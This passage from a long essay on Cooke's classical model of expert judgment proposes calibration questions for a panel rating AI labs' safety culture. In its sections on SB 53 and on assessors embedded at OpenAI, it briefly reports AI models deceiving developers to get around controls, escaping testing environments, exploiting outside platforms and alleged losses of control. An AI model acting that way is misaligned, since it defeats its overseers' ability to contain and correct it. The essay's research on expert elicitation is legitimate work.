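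Cooke preferred to split the questions in half, setting the weights on one half and testing them on the other. In 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions, performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by luck about once in 800 attempts. However, both halves of a study involve the same experts, so the 26 comparisons aren't independent. Performance weighting won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and won one half in the other two. That is still encouraging, but luck would produce nine or more wins in the 11 studies where both halves agreed about 3% of the time.

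Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied Clemen's procedure to more of the Delft panels. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but a year later they found none across 40. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and the original ones, so it is hard to rely much on either result.

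Justin Eggstaff and colleagues then tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies. A study with ten calibration questions has 1,022 splits. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 45 of the 62 studies, and its median was closer to the truth in 74% of about 75 million predictions. The same answers recur in many splits, so the evidence still comes from 62 sets of experts' answers.

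Colson and Cooke applied this approach to 33 newer studies, which were generally better funded and better documented. They concentrated on splits in which 80% of the calibration questions set the weights and the other 20% tested them. A panel with ten questions has 45 such splits. For each study, they averaged the combined scores over all these splits and divided the average for performance weighting by the average for equal weighting. The ratio was above 1, favoring performance weighting, in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 attempts.

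The typical ratio was 1.44 on held-out questions, compared with 3.36 when the same questions set and tested the weights. The result also depends on using 80% of the questions to set the weights. When only 20% were used, performance weighting led in 19 of the 33 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke defend 80% by arguing that weights based on few questions are erratic and unlike those a real panel would use. That seems reasonable, since a real panel uses all its questions, but 80% was also one of the two splits that gave performance weighting the most wins.

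Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, added 16 studies to the 33 and repeated the test.

| Test | Calibration questions held back | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | None | 44 of 45 panels |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
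| Colson and Cooke | About a fifth | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | About a fifth | 42 of 49 studies |

These results overlap because most of the tests before 2017 used the same Delft panels, and the last test includes the 33 studies above it. Cooke invented the method and took part in several of the tests that favour it. But he and Goossens made the Delft data available to other researchers, and performance weighting did slightly better even in Clemen's less favourable test.

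The advantage of performance weighting varied widely between panels. It depended most on how good the best expert was, and hardly at all on the number of experts or calibration questions. In Colson and Cooke's test, the typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score was 1.54 where the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.05, and 1.14 where it was lower. In one study of surgical procedures, performance weighting scored less than half as well as equal weighting.

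### Narrower ranges and less accuracy

Performance weighting scores higher in these tests because it is more informative. In Colson and Cooke's test, its statistical accuracy on held-out questions was about 75% that of equal weighting, but its information score was twice as high. Multiplying 0.75 by 2 gives 1.5, close to the typical ratio of 1.44. In the larger set of 49 studies, accuracy scores averaged 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting.

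Colson and Cooke consider such differences small, since the experts on a single panel often differ by several orders of magnitude. But the test detects moderate overconfidence poorly. A panel with ten calibration questions has only two left for testing, and a pool whose 90% range misses one of those two true values still gets an accuracy score of 0.19.

Using the combined score also assumes that doubling the information is worth losing a quarter of the accuracy, and some users of a panel's answer would disagree. Suppose equal weighting gives a 90% range of 15% to 85% for the share of staff at a lab who could safely get a release delayed, and performance weighting gives 35% to 65%. The wide range is almost no help to an insurer setting a premium, and the narrow one is far more useful if such ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. If they contain it only 80% of the time, the true value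 will fall outside them twice as often as she expects.

A reader who mainly wants a range that honestly reflects the uncertainty should therefore start with equal weights and ask for evidence from held-out questions before accepting a narrower one. Cooke and Goossens themselves see "no scientific objection" to equal weights if their accuracy is acceptable. It was not acceptable in 7 of their 45 panels, where the equal-weight pool scored 0.05 or less. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst could run the held-out test on her own panel, and use equal weights if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights.

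Some readers will look only at the best guess. The classical model doesn't reward experts for medians close to the truth, and in 2008 Cooke reported earlier work that had found no significant difference in the accuracy of medians between equal and performance weighting. Across their 49 studies, however, Cooke and colleagues found that simply averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.58 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. Part of that gap came from averaging medians instead of distributions. The equal-weight pool's median had an error about 1.22 times that of the performance-weighted pool's. Cooke and colleagues don't mention holding back questions for this comparison, so the advantage of performance weighting may be smaller on new questions.

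### Skill or luck

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Those data can help show whether differences between experts' scores are more than luck. They are less useful for establishing validity, because an expert can be good at expressing uncertainty without knowing much about the subject. Cooke and Goossens similarly tell hesitant experts that the people with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes not the best at quantifying their uncertainty.

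To test whether the gaps between experts were luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among its members, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. Suppose one expert has one surprise in ten questions and another has seven. Their accuracy scores might be 0.68 and almost zero, an average of 0.34. After shuffling, each would have about four surprises and a score near 0.10. Shuffling therefore lowers a panel's average score if some members are consistently better than others, but makes no systematic difference if the gaps are luck.

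In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of at least 95% of its shuffled versions. Only two or three such studies would be expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that an analyst who declared the differences real in all 49 panels would be wrong about roughly ten.

Luck is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, but the test may overstate how much experts differ in skill. Calleo's work on related calibration questions implies that an expert with one mistaken belief about a cause shared by several questions could get several answers wrong. Shuffling would spread those errors across the panel, so a single mistaken belief would look like a lasting lack of skill.

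Even when experts differ in skill, a short set of questions may not identify the best one. One panel of 20 experts on future sea-level rise answered 16 calibration questions. Using only 13 of the questions to set the weights gives 560 possible sets, and eight experts received some weight in at least one of them. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights. A lab with a poor rating could fairly ask whether leaving out three different questions would have given another expert the most weight.

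The pooled answer may be more stable than the weights. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Cooke's Classical Model*, de Nooy (2025) removed experts and calibration questions from 49 studies to see how much the pools' accuracy scores changed. Pools from larger panels were more stable, and item weights were among the more stable weighting schemes. But a stable pool can still be wrong, and the thesis doesn't test whether the pools predict new answers better.

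### Overconfident experts

Most experts give ranges that are too narrow. Only 133 of the 516 experts in the 49 studies had an accuracy score that would pass a conventional test at the 5% level. Ecologists did somewhat better in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020), where 23 of 58 experts scored above 0.05 on questions about the Great Barrier Reef.

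An Australian defence study shows how much of this overconfidence an analyst can correct without weighting experts by performance. The Department of Defence wanted to know how many aircraft of a new type it would lose in service. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes how the experts used the IDEA protocol and also answered 14 calibration questions. Eleven of the 20 experts had seen or known of at least one source that contained an answer, so the analysis used only the other nine.

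Before the protocol's discussion stage, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for 5 of the 14 questions, or 36%. When the analysts pooled the same answers with equal weights, the ranges contained the true value for 13, or 93%. The experts were overconfident about different values, so averaging their distributions produced ranges about twice as wide as a typical expert's. Equal weights don't depend on the calibration questions, so this result avoids the flaw in Cooke and Goossens' comparison.

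Discussion helped eight of the nine experts, who typically captured two or three more true values within their ranges, although six of the nine still had accuracy scores below 0.05. It did little for the equal-weight pool, whose ranges already contained nearly all the true values. Before the discussion, weighting experts by performance made the pool more informative, and its ranges still contained 13 of the 14 true values. Afterwards, two of the four versions of performance weighting had lower combined scores than equal weighting. Nine experts are too few to settle which weighting is better, especially since the study used the same questions to set and test the weights. The researchers found no sign of a link between experience and performance, but the sample is also too small to rule one out.

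For a culture panel, this suggests recruiting people who have seen labs from different positions, letting them discuss their answers and averaging their distributions. These steps alone would avoid much of a single expert's overconfidence.

Pooling doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction. In one of the Delft panels, on how quickly airborne particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values were above the equal-weight pool's median estimates, and the pool's accuracy score was 0.001. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert and scored 0.52, but that score was calculated on the same questions used to select her. If a safety culture panel shared such an error, performance weighting would help only if at least one expert was more accurate than the rest.

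### Target questions that nobody checks

Even the tests on held-out questions use calibration questions. *Validation and Expert Judgement*, a short note, lists two ways to test weights on new questions. Analysts can check the experts' answers to the target questions or, if they can't observe the true values, split the calibration questions. They nearly always have to split the calibration questions, because they seldom consult experts about something they could soon observe. Cooke knew of only "a few studies" in which analysts had later learned the answers to the target questions.

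Cooke and Goossens describe a panel of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts who forecast rents for a Dutch property investor. The 16 calibration questions were about published office rents in large cities, and the target questions were about rents for the investor's own properties. After a year, the forecasts were checked against the actual rents. Across all 31 questions, performance weighting had an accuracy score of 0.82 and equal weighting 0.005, although the medians from equal weighting were slightly closer to the actual values. This result supports performance weighting, but it comes from one panel, the scores combine both kinds of question, and the calibration questions were unusually similar to the target questions.

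Experts can also score well on the target questions without having useful knowledge. In another Delft study, financial experts forecast the next morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. Their uncertainty ranges were excellent, but they predicted the price no better than a historical average did.

None of the 49 newer studies was about the culture of an organisation. The closest were probably two panels on human error in aviation. In Colson and Cooke's test, performance weighting scored about 7.5 times as high as equal weighting for the panel on flight crews, the largest advantage in the set. For the panel on air traffic controllers, it made practically no difference. The organisers of a culture panel can't know in advance which result theirs will resemble, so they should publish the answers from both weightings and explain any large gap between them.

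## Calibration questions for experts on AI labs

A panel on safety culture needs calibration questions to compare the two weightings. Panels on crane failures or volcanoes could base theirs on existing measurements. AI labs publish few figures about how they treat safety concerns, but more should appear in 2027, and some already exist in files that outsiders haven't seen.

### Four types of question

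A calibration question can cover the same subject as the target questions or an adjacent one. It can be either a prediction, whose answer becomes known after the experts respond, or a retrodiction, whose answer the analyst already knows. Hanea and Nane rate the four combinations, shown here with invented examples about safety culture.

| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: the share of a lab's safety staff who will leave by June | Reasonably desirable: the result of a lab's unpublished staff survey |
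| Adjacent subject | Reasonably desirable: the result of a nuclear operator's next staff survey | Last resort: the result of an old survey at a railway company |

A question calls for a prediction if its answer has not yet come out, even if the events are already over. Hanea and Nane imagine experts who meet in November 2019 to estimate how many European children went unvaccinated between 2015 and 2018. The World Health Organization will publish the only figures in December, so the experts are making predictions. Similarly, a question about objections to a lab's releases in 2026 calls for a prediction if experts answer it before the figure first comes out in 2027.

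Experts can't look up the answers to prediction questions. Hanea and Nane want a facilitator to work through retrodiction questions with each expert in a remote study, for example on a video call.

Calibration questions that seem to share a subject with the target questions may only be adjacent to them. In another of their examples, an analyst takes calibration questions from confidential reports on salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. These share a subject with target questions about the same provinces, but can count as adjacent if the target is the number of cases in the whole country. By that standard, questions from a staff survey at one lab are close to adjacent for target questions about another lab.

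Hanea and Nane also warn against questions that only test memory. A good question makes experts weigh several uncertainties at once, as the target questions do. They recommend that a couple of specialists help write the questions and then stay off the panel. Excluding them is a real drawback for a panel on AI labs, since few people know the labs well.

### Reports under California's AI safety law

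California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of very large AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law also requires the office to publish anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents every year. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A panel that met in mid-December 2026 could predict the number of incidents and perhaps learn the answer within weeks.

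That number would be a very weak measure of culture, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, such as more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the Hugging Face break-in to be below the threshold. Yet *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. An expert who understands the labs well might therefore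 predict dozens of reported incidents just because they misread the law.

The state attorney general must produce a similar report about warnings from employees. The law's whistleblower protections apply to "covered employees", whom the National Law Review describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A low number of warnings could mean that staff trust their managers, that they are afraid, or that most of those with concerns aren't covered.

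Both reports combine the figures for all the labs, so questions based on them can't test what an expert knows about any one lab. The numbers may also be too small for percentiles to work well.

Better figures may follow, since the governor's November recommendations would widen incident reporting and make independent oversight mandatory, and another new law creates a state registry of AI auditors. But if the definition of an incident changes in 2027, last year's number will be a poor guide to the next one, so a question should specify which definition applies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If all three states publish numbers, they may largely be counting the same incidents.

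### Assessors inside OpenAI

A more promising source became available in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will mainly study models, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company's practices, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, can matter as much to risk as the model does. How OpenAI treats the assessors is also evidence about its culture.

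Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, began a six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, so an analyst could ask experts now what percentage of these requests OpenAI will approve. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

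Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six evaluators will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The share of confirmation requests that OpenAI refuses would make a good calibration question, but Apollo isn't required to count refusals, so the answer may never be published.

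These assessments probably won't show how free OpenAI's staff feel to object. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. One critic told NPR that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

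### Departures and court documents

Staff departures are easier to track because many people announce them or update their public profiles, but interpreting them is harder. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could previously raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to do so. They deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms. A count of departures would not distinguish these three from a researcher who left for a better-paid job, or one whom a lab had good reason to dismiss.

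California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also make internal documents public. If those documents date the alleged losses of control during testing, they would show how many happened before the Hugging Face break-in. But the case could settle before any documents become public, or a judge could keep them sealed.

The table lists seven possible predictions for a panel meeting in mid-December 2026.

| Question | Who will know, and when | Culture | Disclosure |
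|---|---|---|---|
| How many critical safety incidents will California's first report cover? | State officials first, then legislators from 1 January 2027 | Reveals little, because the threshold is so high | Depends on labs recognising and reporting incidents |
| How many employee warnings will the attorney general's first report cover? | The attorney general's office first, then legislators from 1 January | Mixes trust in managers with fear of them | Depends on staff knowing their rights |
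| What percentage of Transluce's requests for more access will OpenAI approve? | Both organisations by mid-January, others when Transluce publishes its report | Shows how managers respond to scrutiny | Transluce can publish refusals |
| What percentage of Apollo's requests for confirmation will OpenAI refuse? | Both organisations in 2027, others only if Apollo gives a count | Shows whether managers confirm unwelcome facts | Depends on how Apollo uses its right to report refusals |
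| How many days before the release of lab X's next model will outside testers get access? | The lab and testers at release, others if the lab publishes dates | Shows whether testing could have affected the release | SB 53 requires large developers to summarise outside testing, but not to give dates |
| What percentage of the people credited in lab X's latest safety report will have left by 30 June 2027? | The lab at once, the analyst in July | May reflect discontent, dismissals or better offers | Needs little help from the lab |
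| What percentage of OpenAI's alleged losses of control came before July 2026? | OpenAI already, others if court documents give dates | Shows whether there were earlier warnings | Depends on the court and any settlement |

The questions about Transluce's requests and staff departures look best. Each asks for a percentage, concerns a single lab and has a good chance of being answered in time to be useful. But a percentage is too coarse when the total is small. If Transluce makes only three requests, the answer can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the organisers should say in advance that the question counts only if there are at least ten requests.

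### Retrodictions and adjacent questions

Summaries that company directors already receive may provide the calibration questions closest to a panel's target questions. Under SB 53, employers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns about catastrophic risk. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that officers and directors must receive summaries of these reports and the responses to them every quarter. A lab could show the summaries to the analyst in confidence, as in the salmonella example. Labs with embarrassing figures would probably refuse, so the questions would come from the better labs.

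Unpublished surveys could also provide calibration questions. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which has called for stronger whistleblower policies, mentions its own survey when discussing whether employees know about their rights. If it shared the results, an analyst could use them for several retrodictions. The analyst would have to tell the experts how the group found its respondents, because people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may be unusually worried.

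| Question | Type | Who knows the answer | Culture | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of concerns reported through lab X's anonymous channel in 2026 led to a change? | Same subject, retrodiction | Officers and directors, and the analyst if the lab agrees | Shows how managers act on reports | Labs choose whether to take part |
| What percentage of respondents to an unpublished survey of lab staff knew their company's whistleblower policy? | Same subject, retrodiction | The survey team, and the analyst if it agrees | Shows whether companies explain the policy | Depends on who chose to respond |
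| What percentage of a nuclear operator's staff will say in its 2027 survey that they can stop unsafe work? | Adjacent subject, prediction | The operator when the survey closes, then the analyst | Tests knowledge of how staff behave elsewhere | Depends on the operator sharing the result |
| What will lab X's next model score on a mathematics test? | Adjacent subject, prediction | The lab first, everyone at release | Reveals nothing | Labs choose which scores to publish |

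Questions like the last one test knowledge of a lab's technology, which someone can have without knowing anything about how its managers treat objections. They are tempting to use because they are plentiful and have clear answers.

### Disguised case files

Organisers could also use old records from other industries. A nuclear plant, airline or hospital may have decades of inspection reports and staff surveys. The analyst would take documents from one period, change identifying details, and ask experts to predict something she can look up in a later record. This is an adjacent retrodiction, the "last resort" in Hanea and Nane's table. Its advantage over every question about AI labs is that enough time has passed to see how the organisation's culture affected its later conduct.

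For example, a file might contain a year of safety committee minutes, audit letters and staff turnover figures from an invented rail maintenance company. Experts could estimate what percentage of staff agreed, in an anonymous survey two years later, that they could stop unsafe work without harming their careers. This question has almost the same form as the target question about delaying a release. It is better than asking whether the company later had a major accident, since major accidents are rare even where the culture is poor.

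Experts might recognise the organisation a file describes. Anyone who has studied industrial safety would recognise Chernobyl or Challenger even in a disguised file, so the files should come from little-known organisations. After each file, the analyst can ask experts to name the organisation and say how sure they are, then discard the answers about that file from anyone who named it correctly. She could also ask a language model to identify the organisation before any expert sees the file.

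The details that identify an organisation are often the ones that explain it, so a good disguise can also hide information that experts need. If the analyst hides that a plant was the only large employer in a remote town, she also hides a reason why workers were reluctant to complain. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tasks in their security tests, the language models lost most of their accuracy. Human experts may also rely on background knowledge that they can't apply to a disguised case.

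The person who assembles a file can also give away the outcome. Someone who knows that a company later got into trouble will tend to pick the alarming memo and leave out the dull ones. A fixed rule, such as including all of one committee's minutes from one year, would prevent this. The analyst should also choose companies at random from an archive, because if half the files come from companies that later had a disaster, experts will soon learn to expect one.

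Skill at reading these files might carry over to judging AI labs for outsiders who rely mostly on documents, like the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, since the task is much the same. It is less likely to carry over for a former employee, whose knowledge comes from having worked with the people involved. She could do badly on the rail company's file and still know more about her old lab than anyone else on the panel. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent subjects.

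Case files are therefore more useful for training and for checking outsiders than for setting everyone's weights. Organisers can also invent cases to compare how harshly raters mark, but an invented company has no later record for experts to predict.

### How many questions

If experts fail a calibration test by missing three or more of ten true values, an expert whose 90% ranges are sound has about a 7% chance of failing. In a panel of 12 such experts, there is a 58% chance that at least one will fail, if their misses are independent. If the test instead has twenty questions and experts fail at six misses, the risk falls to about 1% for each expert, and the chance that at least one of the 12 fails falls to 13%.

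The questions also have to be able to identify overconfident experts. The table shows how often experts of different quality would reach a given number of misses.

| Questions | Misses that count as failing | Sound expert (ranges hold 90%) | Ranges hold 80% | Ranges hold 70% | Ranges hold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 32% | 62% | 95% |
| 15 | 4 or more | 6% | 35% | 70% | 98% |
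| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 76% | 99% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 1% | 20% | 58% | 98% |
| 30 | 6 or more | 7% | 57% | 92% | Over 99% |

With ten calibration questions, a panel can identify nearly all the experts whose ranges contain the true answer only half the time. Even with thirty, it would fail to identify more than 40% of those whose ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time. A panel on lab culture is unlikely to have more than thirty good questions, so it can identify very poorly calibrated experts but can't reliably rank the better ones.

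Hanea and Nane base their minimum of 15 questions on experience, and they say it isn't backed by proper studies of expert fatigue. A culture panel may need to ask more than 15 to get 15 usable answers. If each prediction question has a 70% chance of producing a usable answer, asking 20 gives a 42% chance of getting at least 15, and asking 25 gives a 90% chance.

Related questions increase the number further. If they carry only about 60% as much information as independent ones, as Calleo's estimates suggest, a panel would need about 33 answers to match 20 independent ones. With three percentiles each, every expert would give 99 numbers before any target questions. Rating five labs instead of nine would be more realistic. With three target questions per lab and 25 calibration questions, each expert would then give 120 numbers.

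### Answers that insiders know

Some people on a safety culture panel will already know the answers to calibration questions that are meant to leave them uncertain. A former OpenAI manager may know when the alleged losses of control happened, and a Transluce employee may know which requests OpenAI has refused.

Inside knowledge can hide overconfidence. An expert whose ranges miss the true answer half the time has a 95% chance of three or more misses on ten questions. If she already knows five of the answers, she can miss only the other five, and the chance falls to 50%. Her very narrow ranges on the five known answers would also raise her information score. The classical model could then give her a large weight on questions about other labs, where she has no inside knowledge.

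Before the session, the analyst should ask experts to mark any question whose answer they know or could find out from a colleague. Some experts may be bound by confidentiality, and even giving a narrow range as an answer could reveal a secret, so they should be able to skip a question without explaining why. The analyst can then drop the question for everyone or only for those who marked it.

Dropping a question for only some experts leaves them with different numbers of questions, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two experts each have a fifth of the true values below their ranges, a fifth above, and the rest split evenly around their medians. The one who answered ten questions has a statistical accuracy of 0.10, while the one who answered twenty has 0.006. Both experts' ranges missed 40% of the true values, but twenty answers give stronger evidence than ten that the ranges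 are too narrow. For comparisons between studies, Hanea and Nane recommend calculating each expert's shares from all her answers but using the smallest number of questions in the formula. The same adjustment would work within a panel, but it would ignore some of the evidence.

### Questions that turn on one event

The answers to several of the candidate questions could depend on whether OpenAI became more wary of outsiders after dismissing the three researchers. If it did, it might approve fewer of Transluce's requests and refuse more of Apollo's. More safety staff might leave, and more might take their concerns to the attorney general. An expert who failed to foresee this change would get four questions wrong.

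The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose five of ten questions depend on the same event, which has a 10% chance of happening and would put all five true values outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. She would then have about a 10% chance of missing five or more questions, compared with 0.2% if the questions were independent.

Forecasts of AI progress have already shown this problem. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests, and 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. If the four results were independent, these probabilities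 would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. A simpler explanation is that the superforecasters made one mistake, expecting AI in general to improve more slowly than it did.

To limit how many answers a single event can affect, the organisers can write next to each question the event most likely to produce a surprising answer. If the same event appears more than twice, they should replace some of those questions. They should also spread the questions across labs, which will be hard in early 2027 because so many of the new sources concern OpenAI.

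### Do the weights carry over?

The case for using calibration scores to weight experts on lab culture rests on three premises:

1. Experts differ in how well they express uncertainty about labs.
2. Calibration questions can detect the differences.
3. Doing well on calibration questions takes the same skill as doing well on the target questions.

If all three are true, weights earned on the calibration questions should also improve the answers to the target questions.

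There is good evidence that people differ in forecasting skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, between 2011 and 2015. By tracking accuracy, its organisers could identify forecasters who did substantially better than the baselines. The differences may be smaller among people already chosen for their expertise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. These are differences between groups, so individuals within a group could still vary a lot.

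Large differences are easier to detect than small ones, as the earlier table shows. With 15 or 20 questions, a panel can detect gross overconfidence but not the gap between a good expert and a slightly better one.

The weakest premise is that both kinds of question take the same skill. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasting ability in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to others. In the institute's tournament, specialists gave the four AI results an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters, so the specialists did better. On climate technology, the superforecasters did better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Anyone who chose forecasters by their answers on hydrogen would have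 favoured the group that did worse on AI.

One possible explanation is that specialists expected faster progress in both fields and happened to be right about AI, so their higher score on the AI questions reflected optimism more than skill. Similarly, if 2027 turns out to be a bad year for the labs, the most suspicious experts on a culture panel will score well on the calibration questions, whether or not they can tell a careful lab from a careless one. The organisers can reduce this risk by including some questions where suspicion would lead to high answers and others where it would lead to low ones, though a consistently pessimistic expert could still score well on both. Including labs that are likely to do well would help more.

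More recent forecasts also show why questions about AI progress are a poor basis for weighting experts' judgments of safety culture. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including some from the institute's later panel on AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Weights based on such forecasts could therefore give chief executives a large say in the ratings of their own companies.

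Skill may not carry over between forms of question either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. When the institute tested such systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened, they performed significantly worse. Many questions about culture are conditional, such as whether managers would delay a release if an engineer objected. People may find the change easier than AI systems did, but these results are still a reason to include conditional questions in the calibration set.

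The most direct test would compare accuracy on short-run and long-run questions, but the tournament can't yet provide that comparison. By the time of the institute's analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, covering weapons and climate technology as well as AI. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

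The forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risk than the others, so giving them more weight would, on average, have changed the group's estimates very little. This doesn't show whether they are better at judging long-term risk, because nobody knows the right answers. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes using track records for long-run questions as an open problem.

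Questions about culture at least have shorter horizons than questions about human extinction, and the calibration questions can be much closer to the target questions. A panel could also use its own data to test whether skill carries over from one kind of question to another. It could score each expert separately on questions about what labs disclose, such as days of outside testing, and on questions about how staff behave, such as survey results and departures. If the experts who do well on one set also do well on the other, the skill is probably fairly general. With 12 experts, though, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so several panels might have to combine their results.

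A culture panel's organisers could also compare the experts' scores with that of a simple rule. In the institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two such rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. For a culture panel, the rule could be, for example, that the share of safety staff who leave will match last year's, with a range based on past variation. If this rule scores as well as the experts, a high score shows only that an expert was sensibly cautious.

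The organisers of a first panel should use the calibration questions mainly to exclude experts whose ranges miss the true values far too often, and weight the rest equally, because there is so little evidence that small differences in skill carry over to other questions. This still assumes that an expert who is grossly overconfident on one question about labs is likely to be overconfident on the next, but that is much more plausible than assuming that an expert who scored 0.6 deserves twice the influence of one who scored 0.3.

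## Scoring experts against one another when nothing resolves

Calibration questions can identify a badly overconfident expert, but they can't show who is right about how a particular lab treats people who object. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have developed ways to score people on questions that never resolve, using other raters' answers in place of the true answer. Such a score can give raters a reason to be honest and careful, and it can help an analyst pick out the better ones, though a method may do the first well and the second badly.

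### Closeness to the group

The simplest score is based on the distance between an expert's answer and everyone else's. For a percentage question, the analyst can square the difference between each expert's answer and the median of the other answers, then make the result negative so that closer answers score higher. In the invented Delphi panel of nine, the expert who first said 45% would get the highest possible score. The one who said 70% would come third from the bottom, although the lab's survey result was later 72%.

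When experts are scored against one another, giving her real view is an expert's best strategy only if she expects the others to share it. A former employee who knows something unusual about the lab expects the others to disagree, so she loses points by revealing it. Feedback in a Delphi panel already pulls experts toward the group's view, and this scoring adds a reward for conforming.

An expert's closeness to the group's judgment is still some evidence of accuracy, because groups are usually more accurate than their members. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims. The average participant judged 62% of them correctly, while a majority vote of ten or more participants was correct on almost 70%.

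In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) tested a refined version on 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers with known outcomes. They scored each person against the group's average probability, after moving that average further from 50%. Whichever scoring rule they used, the correlation between these scores and people's true accuracy was above 0.8 in at most six of the 14 sets.

### Peer prediction

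Paying for agreement works especially badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show why in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, using an example about product reviews that also works for labs. Suppose half of all labs have a sound speak-up culture and half have a poor one. A rater has an 85% chance of getting a good impression of a sound lab and a 45% chance of getting a good impression of a poor one. If she gets a bad impression, the next rater still has a 54% chance of getting a good one, so she would say "good" if she were paid for agreement.

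In peer prediction, each rater reports only her impression. The organiser pairs her with a reference rater and uses her report to calculate how likely each possible report from that person is. Her score is

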